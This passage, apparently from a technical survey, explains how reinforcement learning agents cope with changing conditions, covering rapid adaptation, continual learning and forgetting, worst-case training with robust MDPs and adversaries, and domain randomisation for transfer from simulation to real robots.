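The last method adapted too slowly for conditions that kept changing. The 17 physical quantities were harder to estimate than the 8 numbers, which only have to capture how the robot should change its behavior.

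A real four-legged robot with RMA, its feet wrapped in plastic, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. As it began to slip, two of the 8 numbers changed and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The robot also got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, though the simulator had no stairs. These tests are small, with five trials per indoor condition. The robot sometimes fell after sudden drops because it had no camera.

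RMA can only detect changes that affect how the robot moves. It can't detect that the household now wants quiet rather than speed, because that change has no effect on the last half-second of motion. *RoboAda* (2026) applies a related idea to large robot policies already trained by others. It leaves the policy frozen and keeps a probability for each of several explicit hypotheses about what has changed.

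### Learning to adapt

In meta-learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. RL², a method from 2016, uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and receives its last action and reward as inputs. In the maze tasks, each trial consists of several episodes in the same maze, and the memory is cleared only when a new trial starts with a new maze. Training maximises the total reward over the trial, so exploring in the first episode is worthwhile if it helps the agent go straight to the target in the second. During deployment, the weights stay fixed and the agent learns only through its memory. Wibowo and colleagues note that RL² trained on 5 × 5 mazes and that its tests included 9 × 9 ones. Another method, MAML, does change the weights in deployment. Its training produces starting weights that need only a few updates for a new task.

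Both meta-learning approaches depend on new tasks resembling the training tasks. Alegre and colleagues compared MBCD with two meta-learning methods, one that updates its weights and one with a recurrent memory, in mazes where walls and targets moved. MBCD did better even in mazes like those from training. In unfamiliar mazes, its performance dipped briefly, while the meta-learning methods did poorly. MBCD could train new models for these mazes, while the other two could adapt only in ways their training had prepared them for.

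| Approach | Rewards in deployment | Time to adapt | Exploration in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | Needed | Many episodes | After every restart |
| Detection and switching | Needed | Steps for a known context, far longer for a new one | In new contexts |
| RMA | Not needed | Under a second | None |
| RL² | Needed as inputs | Within a trial | Early in each trial |

### The gridworld experiments

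Ordinary algorithms can also adapt just by continuing to train. Wibowo and colleagues tested how well this works for DQN, PPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, by changing one of their five components at a time. The agent moves through a 30 × 30 grid with 10 obstacles and one goal, and sees only the cells around it. Each run has 400 episodes, with a change after episode 250:

- Initial state: the agent starts on the right-hand side instead of at the bottom.
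- Observation: the picture of the surrounding cells shifts by one cell in both directions.
- Policy implementation: the program rounds the network's outputs before choosing an action.
- Dynamics: the obstacles start to move, one cell per step.
- Reward: the penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1, the reward for reaching the goal falls from 10 to 1, and the penalty per move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1.

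The shift adaptation score, or SAS, summarises what happens next. Let "before" be the average success rate over the last 50 episodes before the change, "after" the average over the 150 episodes after it, and "end" the success rate at the end. Then

combined = after − (1 − after)/(2 − after) × (after − before)

SAS = √(combined × end) / (1 + (time/150) × (1 − gain) × (1 − end))

"Gain" is the rise from the lowest point to the end. "Time" is the number of episodes from the change until the agent reaches 90% success after its lowest point. It is 0 if the agent never needed to recover and 150 if it never recovered. A score of 1 means perfect success throughout.

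Over five runs, DQN with moving obstacles averaged 0.844 for "combined", 0.912 for "end", 91 episodes for "time" and 0.252 for "gain". These averages give a numerator of 0.877 and a denominator of 1.04, for a ratio of about 0.84.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | **0.716** | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | **0.733** |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | **0.777** |
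| Dynamics | **0.837** | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | **0.657** | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN ranks first when the obstacles move and last when the starting side changes. PPO ranks last with moving obstacles and first with the shifted picture. Testing only one component could therefore have made any of the three algorithms look the most adaptable. However, scores varied widely between runs, and several of the gaps between algorithms are small by comparison, such as the 0.04 between first and last under policy implementation.

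The scores also reflect factors other than adaptation. PPO had reached only 73% success before the change, against 96% for DQN, so it was probably still learning the original task. Its average success rose slightly after the picture shifted, which may be due more to unfinished training than to adaptation. The "combined" score also partly reflects the earlier success rate, so it understates a fall from a high level. After the picture shifted, DQN succeeded in 44% of episodes and A2C in 56%, yet both have a "combined" value of 0.64. The success rates after the change are at least as informative as the score for choosing an algorithm.

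### What continued learning can cost

An agent that goes on learning can lose skills it already has. In a table of values, an update changes only the entry for the current situation. In a neural network, as *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (2023) explains, an update for one situation changes the outputs for all of them. A vacuum cleaner that adjusts to the winter rug may drive badly on bare floors in spring. A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training loss:

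(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the network's weights, θᵢ* is its value after an earlier task, Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The network may also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures plasticity as the share of the initial error on a test task that the network can remove in a fixed number of updates. If the error falls from 2.0 to 0.5, plasticity is 0.75. According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), plasticity declines because the network's responses to different examples become too alike for it to learn them separately, and because the gradients that drive learning shrink.

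How serious plasticity loss is may depend on how quickly the environment changes. Most experiments switch tasks abruptly, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can keep their plasticity when change is gradual. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that under smooth, continuous change, agents lose performance mainly because they forget what they have learned. Brushes wear gradually, so an agent using them probably has more trouble with forgetting than with plasticity loss.

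An agent can also act unsafely while it is learning. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a Half-Cheetah that repeatedly lost and regained a leg, with a cost for exceeding a speed limit. PPO earned an average reward of 2,079 per task at a total cost of 7,368. Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, earned 1,631 at a total cost of 393. Most of the reduction in cost came from the penalty, since EWC alone had a cost of 6,423. EWC alone also didn't reduce forgetting on this task.

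The trade-off was harsher for a robot arm that had to close a tap, push a button or shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. CPO, an algorithm designed for safety limits, succeeded 85% of the time, but its violations jumped when the task changed from tap to button, even the second time it made that switch, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Safe EWC avoided the jump and cut total violations by almost two-thirds, but it completed only 14% of its tasks. All these agents were told when the task changed, whereas a deployed agent usually has to detect the change itself.

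In security, an opponent may also choose what the agent learns from. An intruder could stage harmless alerts until the defender learns that inspecting machines is a waste of effort, and then attack. Fixing the agent's weights doesn't rule this out, because corrupted rewards can still mislead an agent that learns from its recent history, as RL² does. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker that corrupts some of the rewards such an agent sees in deployment. RMA ignores rewards, but false sensor readings could still mislead it.

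### Freezing the policy or updating it

The argument for updating an agent after deployment is that no training range covers every condition. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should keep learning because conditions that look stationary change over a long enough period. Companies already retrain their models from time to time, but *Position* proposes that the agent itself decide when and how to update. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that if a policy will keep learning, developers should judge it partly by how well it improves once deployed.

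A frozen policy, however, behaves in deployment as it did when its developers tested it, at least in the same situations. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) compares frozen policies with several ways of steering them towards new goals without retraining. Dropping the old policy's preferences altogether sometimes produced the highest returns. Methods that stayed close to the old policy usually balanced higher returns and predictable behaviour better, and in the hardest case strong frozen policies could still perform best. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes continual reinforcement learning as a young field in which no single algorithm is likely to suit every environment. The gridworld experiments can't show whether a frozen policy would have done better, because every agent in them kept learning.

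Whether an agent should update its policy after a change depends largely on how robust the frozen policy is. In the MiniCAGE action-order tests, the blue-first defender scored about 57 points per episode below the specialist for the other order, while the red-first defender scored only about 4 below. Suppose relearning on a live network caused 5,000 points of extra damage. Updating would make up for that loss after about 90 episodes for the blue-first defender, but only after about 1,300 for the red-first defender, and the attacker might have changed again by then.

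Updating also requires a reward, and *Position* limits its argument to deployments where the agent's performance can still be measured. A robot vacuum cleaner can measure how much dirt it picks up. A network defender's reward in training depends on which machines are compromised, and nobody has a list of those on a real network. If the defender learned from alerts instead, it would receive more reward when an intruder triggered none. It therefore seems safer to retrain a network defender in a simulator and test the new policy there before deploying it, with only fast adaptation that keeps the weights fixed happening on the live system.

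## How does training for the worst case protect a policy?

A policy that stays frozen in deployment has to cope with changes its designers can't predict exactly, but they may be able to set plausible limits on how far conditions could differ from the simulator. Robust training looks for the policy with the best worst-case result within those limits. In the MiniCAGE action-order tests, for example, a designer who thought either order was possible would choose the red-first defender, because its worst score was the highest of the three defenders'.

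### The robust MDP

An ordinary MDP has a single set of transition dynamics, P. A robust MDP has an uncertainty set U of possible dynamics. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the objective as

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

where J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P. The minimum is the lowest return that each policy could get, and the maximum picks the policy for which that lowest return is highest. It helps to imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses P.

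Suppose an agent must choose once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 5, and a risky action, which gives 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The simulator uses a success probability of 0.7, but the designer knows only that the true value is between 0.4 and 0.9.

| Action | Expected pay at 0.4 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky | 4 | 7 | 9 |

An agent that relies on the simulator takes the risky action, because 7 is more than 5. A robust agent compares the worst cases, 4 and 5, and takes the safe action. The upper limit of 0.9 has no effect on its choice, which would change only if the lower limit rose above 0.5.

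The robust agent gives up 2 if the simulator is right and gains 1 if the true probability is 0.4. The risky action is better by other criteria. If every probability between 0.4 and 0.9 were equally likely, its average reward would be 6.5. A designer who wanted to limit regret would also choose it, because it falls short of the better action by at most 1, while the safe action can fall short by 4.

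For a series of decisions, the robust Bellman equation gives the best return that the agent can guarantee from each state:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

U(s, a) contains the possible distributions over next states after action a in state s. In the example, nothing follows the decision, so V(s′) is 0 and the equation gives the larger of 5 and 4. To solve a longer problem, a program starts with any guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side, computed for every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce it to 1% of its initial size.

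### Choosing the worst case separately in each state

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the dynamics for each state-action pair can vary independently of the others, an assumption called sa-rectangularity. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose the dynamics for all the actions in a state together, but still separately from other states.

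Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it lets the adversary choose transition probabilities in each state regardless of its choices elsewhere. A policy can choose actions the same way, which is why a program can solve an ordinary MDP one state at a time. Under rectangularity, finding the worst case for a fixed policy amounts to solving an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's "actions" are transition probabilities.

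The two versions can give very different answers. Suppose a robot has to choose between two corridors whose chances of being open add up to 1. An s-rectangular set can include this constraint, so a robot that chooses by tossing a coin gets through half the time, whatever the adversary does. An sa-rectangular set allows both corridors to be blocked at once, so no policy can guarantee any chance of getting through. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to be random, as in this example, while an sa-rectangular set always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

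Even s-rectangularity can make a policy too cautious, because it ignores causes that several states share. Suppose the robot faces the earlier choice between 5 and a risky 10 in two rooms with a sloping floor. Nobody knows which way the floor slopes, but the slope helps in one room as much as it hinders in the other, so the probabilities of success are p and 1.3 − p. Taking the risk in both rooms gives an average total reward of 13 for any p, while playing safe in both gives 10. A rectangular set allows the floor to slope against the robot in both rooms at once, which lowers the worst-case average for taking both risks to 8. The robot therefore plays safe twice and gets 3 less on average than if it had taken both risks.

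Dropping rectangularity makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, including when the set is convex, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. The proof constructs an uncertainty set for which computing the worst-case return also determines whether a graph has a round trip that visits every point once, a classic hard problem. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that rectangular sets are the only ones the Bellman approach can handle in general. Researchers have found exceptions, such as sets in which a few independent factors determine all the transition probabilities.

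The best policy may also need memory. Suppose the same corridor is blocked on every trip. A robot that always tosses a coin gets through on 50 of 100 trips on average, while one that remembers the result of its first trip gets through on 99.5. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that memory can help when the set contains only a few separate models, here "left blocked" and "right blocked". The advantage disappears if the set also includes a model in which each corridor is open at random half the time, because under that model the first trip reveals nothing about the next.

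### How large should the uncertainty set be?

A designer usually starts from an estimate of the dynamics and builds an uncertainty set of all dynamics within some distance of it. If the estimate comes from data, the designer can use statistics to choose the distance. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) builds its uncertainty sets with hypothesis tests. In the worked decision, 7 successes in 10 trials would give a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.89, close to the range assumed there. With 70 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 0.60 to 0.78. The worst case for the risky action is then 6, so the robust agent takes it too.

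If a set of possible dynamics estimated from data has a 95% chance of containing the true dynamics, the policy's true expected return has at least a 95% chance of matching or exceeding the worst case computed over that set. This guarantee holds in deployment only if the data come from similar conditions.

Sets that cover the true dynamics are often larger than they need to be. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, call the results of existing methods "impractically conservative". Their method uses prior knowledge and keeps the same guarantee on the return without requiring the set to be a confidence region. The worked decision suggests why this is possible. Only the lower limit on the probability of success matters there, so the interval doesn't also need to guard against a high probability.

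The shape of the uncertainty set often matters more than its size, according to *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019). *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shapes for uncertainty about the values of actions. A box allows every action to have its lowest plausible value at once, even if those values could not occur together. An ellipsoid can account for errors that tend to occur together.

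Without data from deployment, the designer has to pick a radius and test it. The radius is often measured in total variation, which is half the L1 error from the simulation lemma. A radius of 0.3 lets the adversary move 30 percentage points of probability from good outcomes to bad ones, enough to cut the 0.7 in the worked decision to 0.4. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) tried radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on a control task with changes to forces, actions and the length of a pole. Policies trained with too small a radius overfitted to the unchanged environment, and the benefit of increasing the radius levelled off at about 0.4 to 0.6. These values may not suit other tasks, because the adversary can use its allowance at every step. In the earlier trap example, a radius of 0.01 halved the return at γ = 0.99.

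Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from the estimate p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s′) log( q(s′) / p(s′) )

The inner minimum in the Bellman equation covers infinitely many distributions, but for a KL set of radius δ it reduces to a search over a single number λ:

min E_q[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ }

In the worked decision, the robust agent switches to the safe action once δ exceeds about 0.09. The set includes a success probability of 0.4 once δ reaches about 0.19, and the adversary can make failure certain once δ reaches log(1/0.3), or about 1.2.

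### How much data does robust training need?

Most theory on this question assumes a finite number of states S and actions A, and a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action on request. To get within ε of the best possible return, ordinary reinforcement learning then needs of the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, apart from logarithms. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, work out how much more a KL set requires. The answer depends on the radius and on the smallest non-zero transition probability in the simulator.

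Suppose that probability is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and the radius is 0.5. The best earlier upper bound was 10,000 times the number of samples ordinary learning needs. The new upper bound is about 140 times that number and the new lower bound is about 80 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a very small radius, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning. For a radius above log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, it needs only about 100 samples per state and action, because the adversary can force the worst possible outcome every time and the agent only has to learn which outcomes can happen, not their probabilities.

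With a total variation set, robust learning can even need less data than ordinary learning. The best known result, which Wang and colleagues summarise, is

SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × min(1/δ, 1/(1 − γ))

At γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.4, this is one-fortieth of the ordinary requirement, probably because an adversary that can divert 40% of the probability to the worst state at every step makes distant rewards almost irrelevant, which shortens the effective horizon.

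A real agent can't request samples from any state it likes. *ORVIT* (2025) drops the assumption that it can and has the agent learn a robust policy while acting in the training environment. For an uncertainty set based on the χ² distance, *ORVIT*'s bound grows in proportion to the set's radius, as the bounds for simulators do.

### Training against an adversary that applies forces

Tables of states and exact minimisation are impractical for a walking robot, so deep learning methods train a second network as the adversary. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an error in a physics simulator acts like an unexpected force. Higher friction, for example, is an extra force against the direction of motion. Their method, RARL, works as follows:

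1. Start with a random policy for the agent and another for the adversary.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the agent to earn reward while the adversary pushes it.
3. Freeze the agent and train the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the agent's.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

The adversary pushes on the torso and both feet of Half-Cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, and on the foot of Hopper, a one-legged robot. It can also do things the agent can't, such as change the friction mid-run. Random pushes would seldom hit the agent when it is weakest, and the agent could learn to exploit an adversary whose behavior never changed.

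In RARL, the adversary's maximum force takes the place of the radius. With a maximum of zero, RARL is ordinary training. If the maximum is too high, the adversary can always stop the agent, which then learns nothing.

RARL doesn't guarantee worst-case performance, because the trained adversary may fail to find the worst case, as the attackers that KataGo learned to beat did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts RARL with robust Q-learning, which needs an explicit uncertainty set but gives exact worst-case guarantees in small problems.

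### Adversaries that change observations or actions

Training for sensor errors requires a different adversary, one that changes what the policy observes and leaves the environment alone. ATLA, one of 17 algorithms in the *RobustRLlib* library (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses this kind of adversary. When the true state is s, the policy receives s + d, where the adversary chooses d within a set limit. The next state still depends on s. The vacuum cleaner might receive a picture shifted by a few centimetres and steer into a door frame that hasn't moved. As in RARL, the policy and the adversary take turns training.

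A variant, ATLA-SA, also discourages the policy from changing its action sharply after a small change in the observation. This helps if the change is an error, but it could do harm where a small difference matters, such as in the distance to the top of the stairs.

Action-robust training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced in 2019, lets an adversary interfere with the agent's actions. In one version, the adversary's action b replaces the agent's action a with probability α. In the other, the system carries out a blend of the two actions, (1 − α)a + αb. If the vacuum cleaner drives along the top of the stairs for five steps and α is 0.1, the adversary in the first version has a 41% chance of taking control at least once. Taking control once is enough to send the robot over the edge, so a robust policy stays away from the stairs. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, note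 that α limits the adversary's influence by design, but that the method suits errors in actions better than lasting changes in the dynamics.

### Robustness from random actions

Some ordinary algorithms may already provide a degree of robustness. Entropy-regularised algorithms, such as Soft Actor-Critic, reward the agent for keeping its actions varied. They maximise

E[ Σ r(s, a) + αH(π(· | s)) ]

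where the entropy H is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions, and α here sets how much that counts. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that with α = 1 this objective equals the policy's worst-case return over a certain set of reward functions. Apart from a constant, the worst of these functions is

r(s, a) − log π(a | s)

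which lowers the reward most for the actions that the policy takes most often. If two actions pay 2 and 1, the entropy-regularised policy takes the better one 73% of the time. The worst-case reward function then pays the same for both, so an adversary gains nothing by predicting the choice.

The result for changes in the dynamics is weaker. Training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return only if the agent uses a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original reward and on how random the next state is. Calculating that randomness can require a good model of the environment. The set of dynamics that the bound covers grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger α gives more protection. But this set differs from the usual KL sets, and Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether the protection extends to those.

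They also tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to insert a peg into a hole, searching for the shift in the hole's position that harmed each policy most. When the shift was small, the ordinary and entropy-regularised policies both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-regularised policy still worked, and at larger shifts neither did. The ordinary policy always took the same route to the hole, while the entropy-regularised policy had learned many routes.

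### Performance in normal conditions

The most common objection to worst-case training is that it worsens performance in normal conditions. In the worked decision, it loses 2 whenever the simulator is right. *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (2019) shows the same effect in a model of epidemic control. As the uncertainty set grew, the policy switched to inspections at lower estimated probabilities of an epidemic.

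Training against an adversary doesn't always reduce normal performance. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and found that RARL earned higher average rewards than ordinary training on four simulated robots, even when tested without disturbances. Practising against an adversary may have helped the agents find better ways to move. Lee and Lee, however, report that an adversary without proper limits often ruins normal performance, so much seems to depend on how well the designer sets those limits.

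### Unstable training

Training two networks against each other can also fail. The goal is an equilibrium between agent and adversary, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that finding one can be prohibitively hard with deep networks. In practice, the adversary may improve faster than the agent. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several versions of this training on simulated driving. The RARL variants did badly on safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the agent to recover. Training went better with a form of fictitious play in which the adversary had a partly cooperative reward.

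Other remedies change the game itself. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, have the agent take the adversary's likely response into account when it updates its policy, and aim for environments that are challenging but still solvable. Lee and Lee instead make the adversary maximise a ratio:

total cost to the agent / total squared force

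The adversary tries to maximize the ratio of the agent's cost to the squared size of the forces it applies, so doubling every force helps it only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. On a double pendulum, this method had the lowest cost of those compared at every force level, including one above the training limit. Its advantage was less clear on a single pendulum, which is an easier task. Lee and Lee say that the ratio provides no formal guarantee.

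### Changes outside the set

A robust MDP's guarantee applies only within its uncertainty set, though the policy may also handle some shifts outside it. Lee and Lee's double-pendulum controller was trained only against forces, yet it also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of changed masses. But such transfer is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues found that the kind of shift a method claims to target doesn't reliably indicate where it will do well.

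Enlarging the set may not help either. A KL set of any radius excludes outcomes that have zero probability in the simulator, because allowing them would make the divergence infinite. A KL set around the blue-first version of MiniCAGE therefore can't cover the switch to red-first order, because an attacker can escalate before the defender removes its access only when red moves first. A total variation set can include this change, but if the attacker always escalated at that moment, the radius would have to be 1, which allows any outcome.

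For a change like this, the designer would do better to include both orders in the set explicitly, or to train an adversary that picks the order at each step. Either approach requires the designer to recognise first that the order could change.

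## How does training on varied environments help a policy generalise?

Worst-case training prepares a policy for the most harmful dynamics in a set. A more common approach is to train on many versions of the environment and maximise the average return over them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a collection as a contextual MDP. The context c contains whatever differs between versions, such as the friction of the floor or the seed from which a program generates a game level. At the start of each episode, c is drawn from a distribution p(c), and it stays fixed until the episode ends. It can affect the initial state, the observations, the dynamics and the reward, but not the action space. If the agent can't observe c, it faces a POMDP even when it observes everything else.

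The designer trains on one set of contexts and tests on another. In zero-shot generalisation, the policy gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand, though it may adapt within an episode. Researchers often report the generalisation gap:

gap = average return in training contexts − average return in test contexts

A policy can have a small generalisation gap and still perform poorly. For example, one that acts at random will usually have a gap near zero. The gap also depends on where the test contexts come from. New levels from the same generator are an easier test than a real robot, because reality may not match any setting of the simulator.

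### Domain randomisation

The standard way to train on a contextual MDP is domain randomisation:

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary and a range for each, such as floor friction between 0.4 and 1.0.
2. At the start of every episode, draw a value for each parameter, usually uniformly from its range.
3. Run the policy and update it to raise its average return over the sampled episodes.
4. Repeat the sampling and updating until the return stops improving, then test the policy on new values or on the real system.

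Training on varied environments predates deep learning. A 1995 experiment added random noise to a robot's sensors and actuators during learning, and *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes it as arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Newer methods vary the simulator's own parameters, and it helps to keep drawing new values throughout training. For a standard linear control problem, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) show in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that sampling new systems at every update gives better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed sample.

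### What an average can hide

Domain randomisation maximises

J(π) = Σ p(c) J(π, c)

where J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c. A rare context has little weight in this sum. Suppose 5% of the simulated flats have thick carpet. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives fast earns 10 on bare floors and 0 on carpet, where it gets stuck, while one that drives slowly earns 9 on both. Driving fast averages 9.5 and driving slowly averages 9, so training favours a policy that fails in every carpeted flat. That changes only if more than 10% of the flats have carpet.

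A policy with memory could avoid the choice by starting slowly, comparing its motor commands with the distance covered, and speeding up on bare floors, for an average close to 9.95. A memoryless policy has to compromise if the two floors look the same.

Sometimes no compromise works. Suppose a robot should follow a line, its distance x from the line doubles at each step unless it steers, and half of the simulated robots have their steering wired backwards:

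x′ = 2x + bu, with b = 1 or b = −1

A rule without memory sets the steering command to u = −kx, which multiplies the distance by 2 − bk at each step. The distance shrinks only if k is between 1 and 3 for normal wiring (b = 1), or between −3 and −1 for reversed wiring (b = −1), so no single k works for both. A policy that remembers its last command can steer once, work out b from the result and return to the line on the next step. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies collections of systems where no fixed linear rule stabilises every member but a controller with a short history does.

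Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that domain randomisation can succeed without any real-world data under mild conditions. They also emphasise the importance of memory. Giving the policy the true context instead is difficult because a deployed robot usually can't measure it. Direct access to the context also did not always help in earlier experiments described in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

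### How many training levels does an agent need?

Early evidence came from video games whose levels a program can generate without limit. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs past obstacles to a coin. They trained agents for 256 million steps on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

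| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new | Larger network: training | Larger network: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks could largely memorise the training set, and both had a gap of about 33 points. The larger network needed far fewer levels than the smaller one to close the gap. In a maze game that required memory, the gap was still 24 points with 1,000 levels and disappeared only at about 128,000.

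Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the training levels. In another experiment, the training levels always came in the same order, and failing one ended the episode. The agents appeared to make good progress through the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

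These results concern new levels that vary in the same ways as the training levels. The CoinRun agents that ran past a moved coin had trained on more than enough levels to close the gap in the table, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped them.

### A robot hand and automatic randomisation

Choosing randomisation ranges by hand is laborious, and the right ranges can change with the hardware. The AI company OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target orientations. The policy originally reached an average of 18.8 targets in a row on the real hand, but 4.0 after changes to the hand and the simulation.

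Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice with automatic domain randomisation (ADR). Training starts in a single environment calibrated to the real hand, and the ranges widen as the policy improves:

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the top or bottom of its current range. Draw the others as usual.
2. Run the policy and record how well it does.
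3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. Widen the range there if the average is above an upper threshold, and narrow it if the average is below a lower one.
4. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training on the cube, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The table shows average successes. The block task stopped at 50 targets, and a fully scrambled cube required 43 moves.

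| Training | Block in simulation | Block on the real hand | Cube on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, about two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| ADR, about two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| ADR, much longer and with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 |

The two-week runs are the fair comparison because they used the same amount of computation. On the block, ADR did slightly worse in simulation and about five times better on the real hand. The best policy completed the full cube sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. The policy relied on an existing program to work out the moves and on sensors inside the cube to report the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy never completed the full sequence.

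Randomising the images mattered even more for the vision network. When trained without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. Randomising the lighting, materials and camera positions changed these errors to 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

The policy had a memory and seems to have used it to identify the conditions it was operating in. In simulation, it took about 5.6 seconds to turn the cube over on the first attempt and eventually settled at about 4 seconds. Erasing its memory partway through slowed it down again temporarily. Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The network's accuracy was close to chance at the start of a run and later exceeded 80%, although nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size.

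### Walking robots

Faster simulators have since made this kind of training fast. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that in 2022, researchers trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of copies at once, and the policy worked on the real robot. The robot's body can also be part of the context. A 2025 study covered by He and Xu trained walking policies on about 1,000 generated bodies. The policies generalised better as the number of bodies grew, and they worked on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid that were not in the training set.

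Several humanoid policies from 2026 also ran on real robots without further training. In *AdaptManip* (2026), a Unitree G1 lifts and delivers boxes after training on boxes that varied in mass, size, centre of mass and friction with the table. The robot in *Now You See That* (2026) climbs stairs using raw images from a depth camera. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the real robot can't measure its own forward speed, so the policy has to infer it from a short history of observations.

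Policies trained in simulation often need changes before they work on a real robot. When *HuMBLE* (2026) first tried its policy on a real G1 robot, the ankles were too stiff. It fixed this by training on rough floors, with a random height for each point on a 10 cm grid. Training still began on a flat surface so that the policy could learn the style of human movement before dealing with bumps.

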